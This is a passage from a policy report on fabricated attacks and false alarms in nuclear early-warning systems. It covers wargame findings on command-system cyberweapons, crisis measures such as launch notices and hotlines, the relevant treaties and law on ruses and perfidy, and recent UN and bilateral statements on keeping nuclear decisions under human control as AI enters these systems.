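| Neither side has it | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the cyberweapon used them in the second. Many of these teams were confident that their cyberweapon would work, although it was described with just as much uncertainty as the rival's. The weapon was so attractive that over 30% of the teams without one still included it in their plans for the second scenario.

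The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams each, so 21% is about six teams and 11% is about three. If the cyberweapon made no difference and the groups were equal in size, the chance that all nine teams came from the groups that had it would be less than one in 500. But the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

When only the rival had the cyberweapon, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that being vulnerable to it made them more restrained about nuclear use. This is evidence against the common fear that a state will launch early because it might lose the ability to launch later.

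But some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or to an automatic system. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. A third party could have started a nuclear war between that team and its rival by disabling the command system, if the commanders blamed the rival.

The games did not test false warnings. The cyberweapon blocked launches, and the players received accurate information about the rival's actions. The results are therefore evidence of how people react to a weakness in their command system, but only indirect evidence of whether they would believe a fabricated attack. Volunteers spending three hours on an imaginary crisis may also behave differently from a real cabinet, although this limitation applies to any experiment on nuclear war.

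### What states can do in a crisis

#### Notify launches beforehand

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier rockets from the site, and on Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile might have started an attack by exploding high above Russia to blind the radars. The radar crew passed on a warning, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen.

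Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a mistaken launch, and some think the danger was small. The failure is still instructive because it happened without any attempt at deception. A foreign ministry that receives a launch notice has to pass it to the radar crew, and the sender can ask the warning centre to confirm that it received the notice.

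The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. This duty is separate from New START, so it did not end when that treaty expired in February 2026. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests under a 2005 agreement. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement, also covers space launches, but China and Pakistan have not joined it.

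A false notice of a missile test could disguise a real attack. Warning centres therefore need to authenticate notices and keep tracking the missile to check that it follows the announced path.

#### Ask through a hotline

If an unexpected missile appears, the quickest way to learn more may be to ask the state that seems to have launched it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carries written messages, which are easier to translate accurately than speech and leave a record. Using an encrypted text link also prevents an attacker from deceiving either side with a deepfaked voice over the hotline.

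In June 1967, President Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to explain a military movement that Soviet leaders might have misread. Israeli forces had attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, and the United States was sending aircraft from a carrier. Johnson told the Soviet leaders that the aircraft's only purpose was to investigate.

A hotline helps only if both sides use it. When an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan by accident in March 2022, India did not publicly acknowledge the launch for two days, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

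There may not be time for an answer, either. Marsh estimates that a US president would have time for a short exchange if the missile came from another continent, but not if it came from a nearby submarine. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan may also have too little time.

#### Share evidence

A denial alone is weak evidence, because a real attacker would also deny attacking. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as proof that a missile is still in its silo, is more useful. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack after two alarms was 9% once the defender allowed for fabrication. If an innocent state could supply convincing proof 80% of the time and a real attacker could fake it 10% of the time, receiving the proof would cut that chance to about 1%.

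Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched US missile-warning data together, in case the year-2000 computer bug caused false alarms. Later that year the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened. Governments worry that shared data will reveal what their sensors can and can't detect. They can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to share only a few items, such as a missile's launch point and direction. They can also digitally sign the data so that the recipient can tell if a third party altered it on the way.

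#### Stand down

Once a state finds that an alarm was false, its own precautions may have become the main danger. The other side may be watching the aircraft that the state launched in response. A commander can first stop further alert measures and announce this over the hotline, then reverse the existing ones in an order that the other side can observe. It makes sense to start with those that forces could quickly repeat if the attack turned out to be real.

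The plan also has to cancel automatic measures. In June 1980, one such measure launched an American airborne command post after NORAD had ruled out an attack.

### What the agreements require

Three agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Russia inherited, touch on false inputs. All three appear to remain in force, since none has expired and neither government has announced that it is withdrawing.

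| Agreement | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accident measures agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice if warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war | Unlimited duration |
| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships, or by aircraft on its aircraft and ships over the high seas | Renews itself every three years |
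| Dangerous military activities agreement, 1989 | No interference with command networks that could harm the other side's personnel or equipment | In force since 1990, with no end date |

The 1971 agreement comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers interference with missile warning systems and the communications that serve them, whoever is responsible. If the United States found false data in its warning network and suspected a third party, it would have to tell Russia about any such incident that could lead to nuclear war. The notice would alert Russia that someone might be trying to provoke both countries. But each state judges for itself whether the risk is great enough to require notice, and the agreement does not forbid interference.

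Giving notice would help Russia if it had sent the false data itself as a probe, because the notice would confirm that the United States had detected the interference. The notice can leave out how the defender discovered it. Revealing the detection is usually better than letting a nuclear crisis grow.

The 1972 agreement covers ships and aircraft that behave as if they were attacking. It forbids ships to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship of the other side, and it forbids aircraft to simulate the use of weapons. It does not clearly cover a radar ghost like the one off Cuba in 1962, which would imitate an attack with no aircraft present.

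The 1989 agreement applies in peacetime and defines interference as actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the means of sending signals and information. Jamming fits this definition well, but false data might not, because the network could keep working normally while carrying it. The interference must also be capable of harming people or equipment, so a covert test of how operators respond could fall outside the agreement.

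China, India and Pakistan are not parties to any of these, and non-state groups can't be. Some experts have proposed a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, but the Modern War Institute notes that it would do little to stop non-state groups or groups that a government secretly supports. Schneider and colleagues think a norm against using the cyberweapon would be hard to reach because players wanted to use it so much, and that states could not verify that their rivals were obeying the norm.

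### Ruses, perfidy and the gap in peacetime

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or "induce him to act recklessly". Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Sending imitation fighters to make a radar crew reveal itself is therefore lawful in itself.

The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means making the enemy believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone, and then betraying that belief. Pretending to surrender in order to shoot is perfidy, and so is pretending to be a civilian. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts a ban on perfidy.

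The distinction depends on what the deceiver exploits. A decoy exploits the enemy's military judgement, and the enemy can respond by looking more carefully. But soldiers who have seen a false surrender, which exploits their willingness to spare people, may shoot at the next group that really surrenders. Similarly, a military drone that posed as an airliner in order to kill would put every real airliner nearby in greater danger.

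These rules apply only in armed conflict. The Chinese military drone that broadcast the identity of a Belarusian cargo plane over the South China Sea was flying in peacetime and attacked nobody, so the ban on perfidy did not apply. Other law covers parts of the problem. States must have regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they fly military ones, and the United Nations Charter forbids them to threaten or use force against each other. International radio regulations prohibit false or misleading signals, but the treaty behind them leaves states largely free to run their military radio installations as they wish.

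A third party that fabricated an attack to start a war between two other states would probably break the general rule against intervening in their affairs. But no widely adopted treaty specifically forbids feeding false data to another state's warning system in peacetime, and doing so could cause far more harm than most battlefield tricks.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Recent diplomacy has focused on whether people or AI will control nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear systems and observed that existing initiatives mostly aim to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

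On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published its own statement, and neither statement created a legal duty or a way to check compliance. The public agreement matters, but its wording covers only the final decision, so a president could comply with it and still launch because of fabricated data.

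France and Britain have made a broader commitment to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions. "Informing" could include warning systems, in which case people would have to be involved before the president or prime minister hears of an attack. But those people could still depend on software for what they know, as they could under the American rules.

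The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records both commitments. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also expresses concern that AI could fail, give misleading outputs or be open to "exploitation or intrusion". It does not ask states to authenticate their warning data or report interference.

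The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear weapon state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The states that supported it therefore have no nuclear weapons and would not have to change anything.

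A companion resolution on military AI in general passed the committee 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but its delegation said this one could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare thinks the US vote against the nuclear resolution reflects the same outlook. Japan abstained on the nuclear resolution because it wanted to weigh AI's opportunities against its risks, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

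The American objection is weak because the resolution sets up no regulator and lets states decide how to carry it out. A better criticism is that a promise of human control would be almost impossible to verify, because no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear command software.

The same division appeared a year later. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

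A duty to report interference, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1971, would protect more directly against a fabricated attack. The United States and China have no published equivalent, and neither do India and Pakistan. Governments could accept such a duty without opening their software to inspection or giving up AI. If two governments both received strange data, the duty would give them a reason to compare it before either acted.
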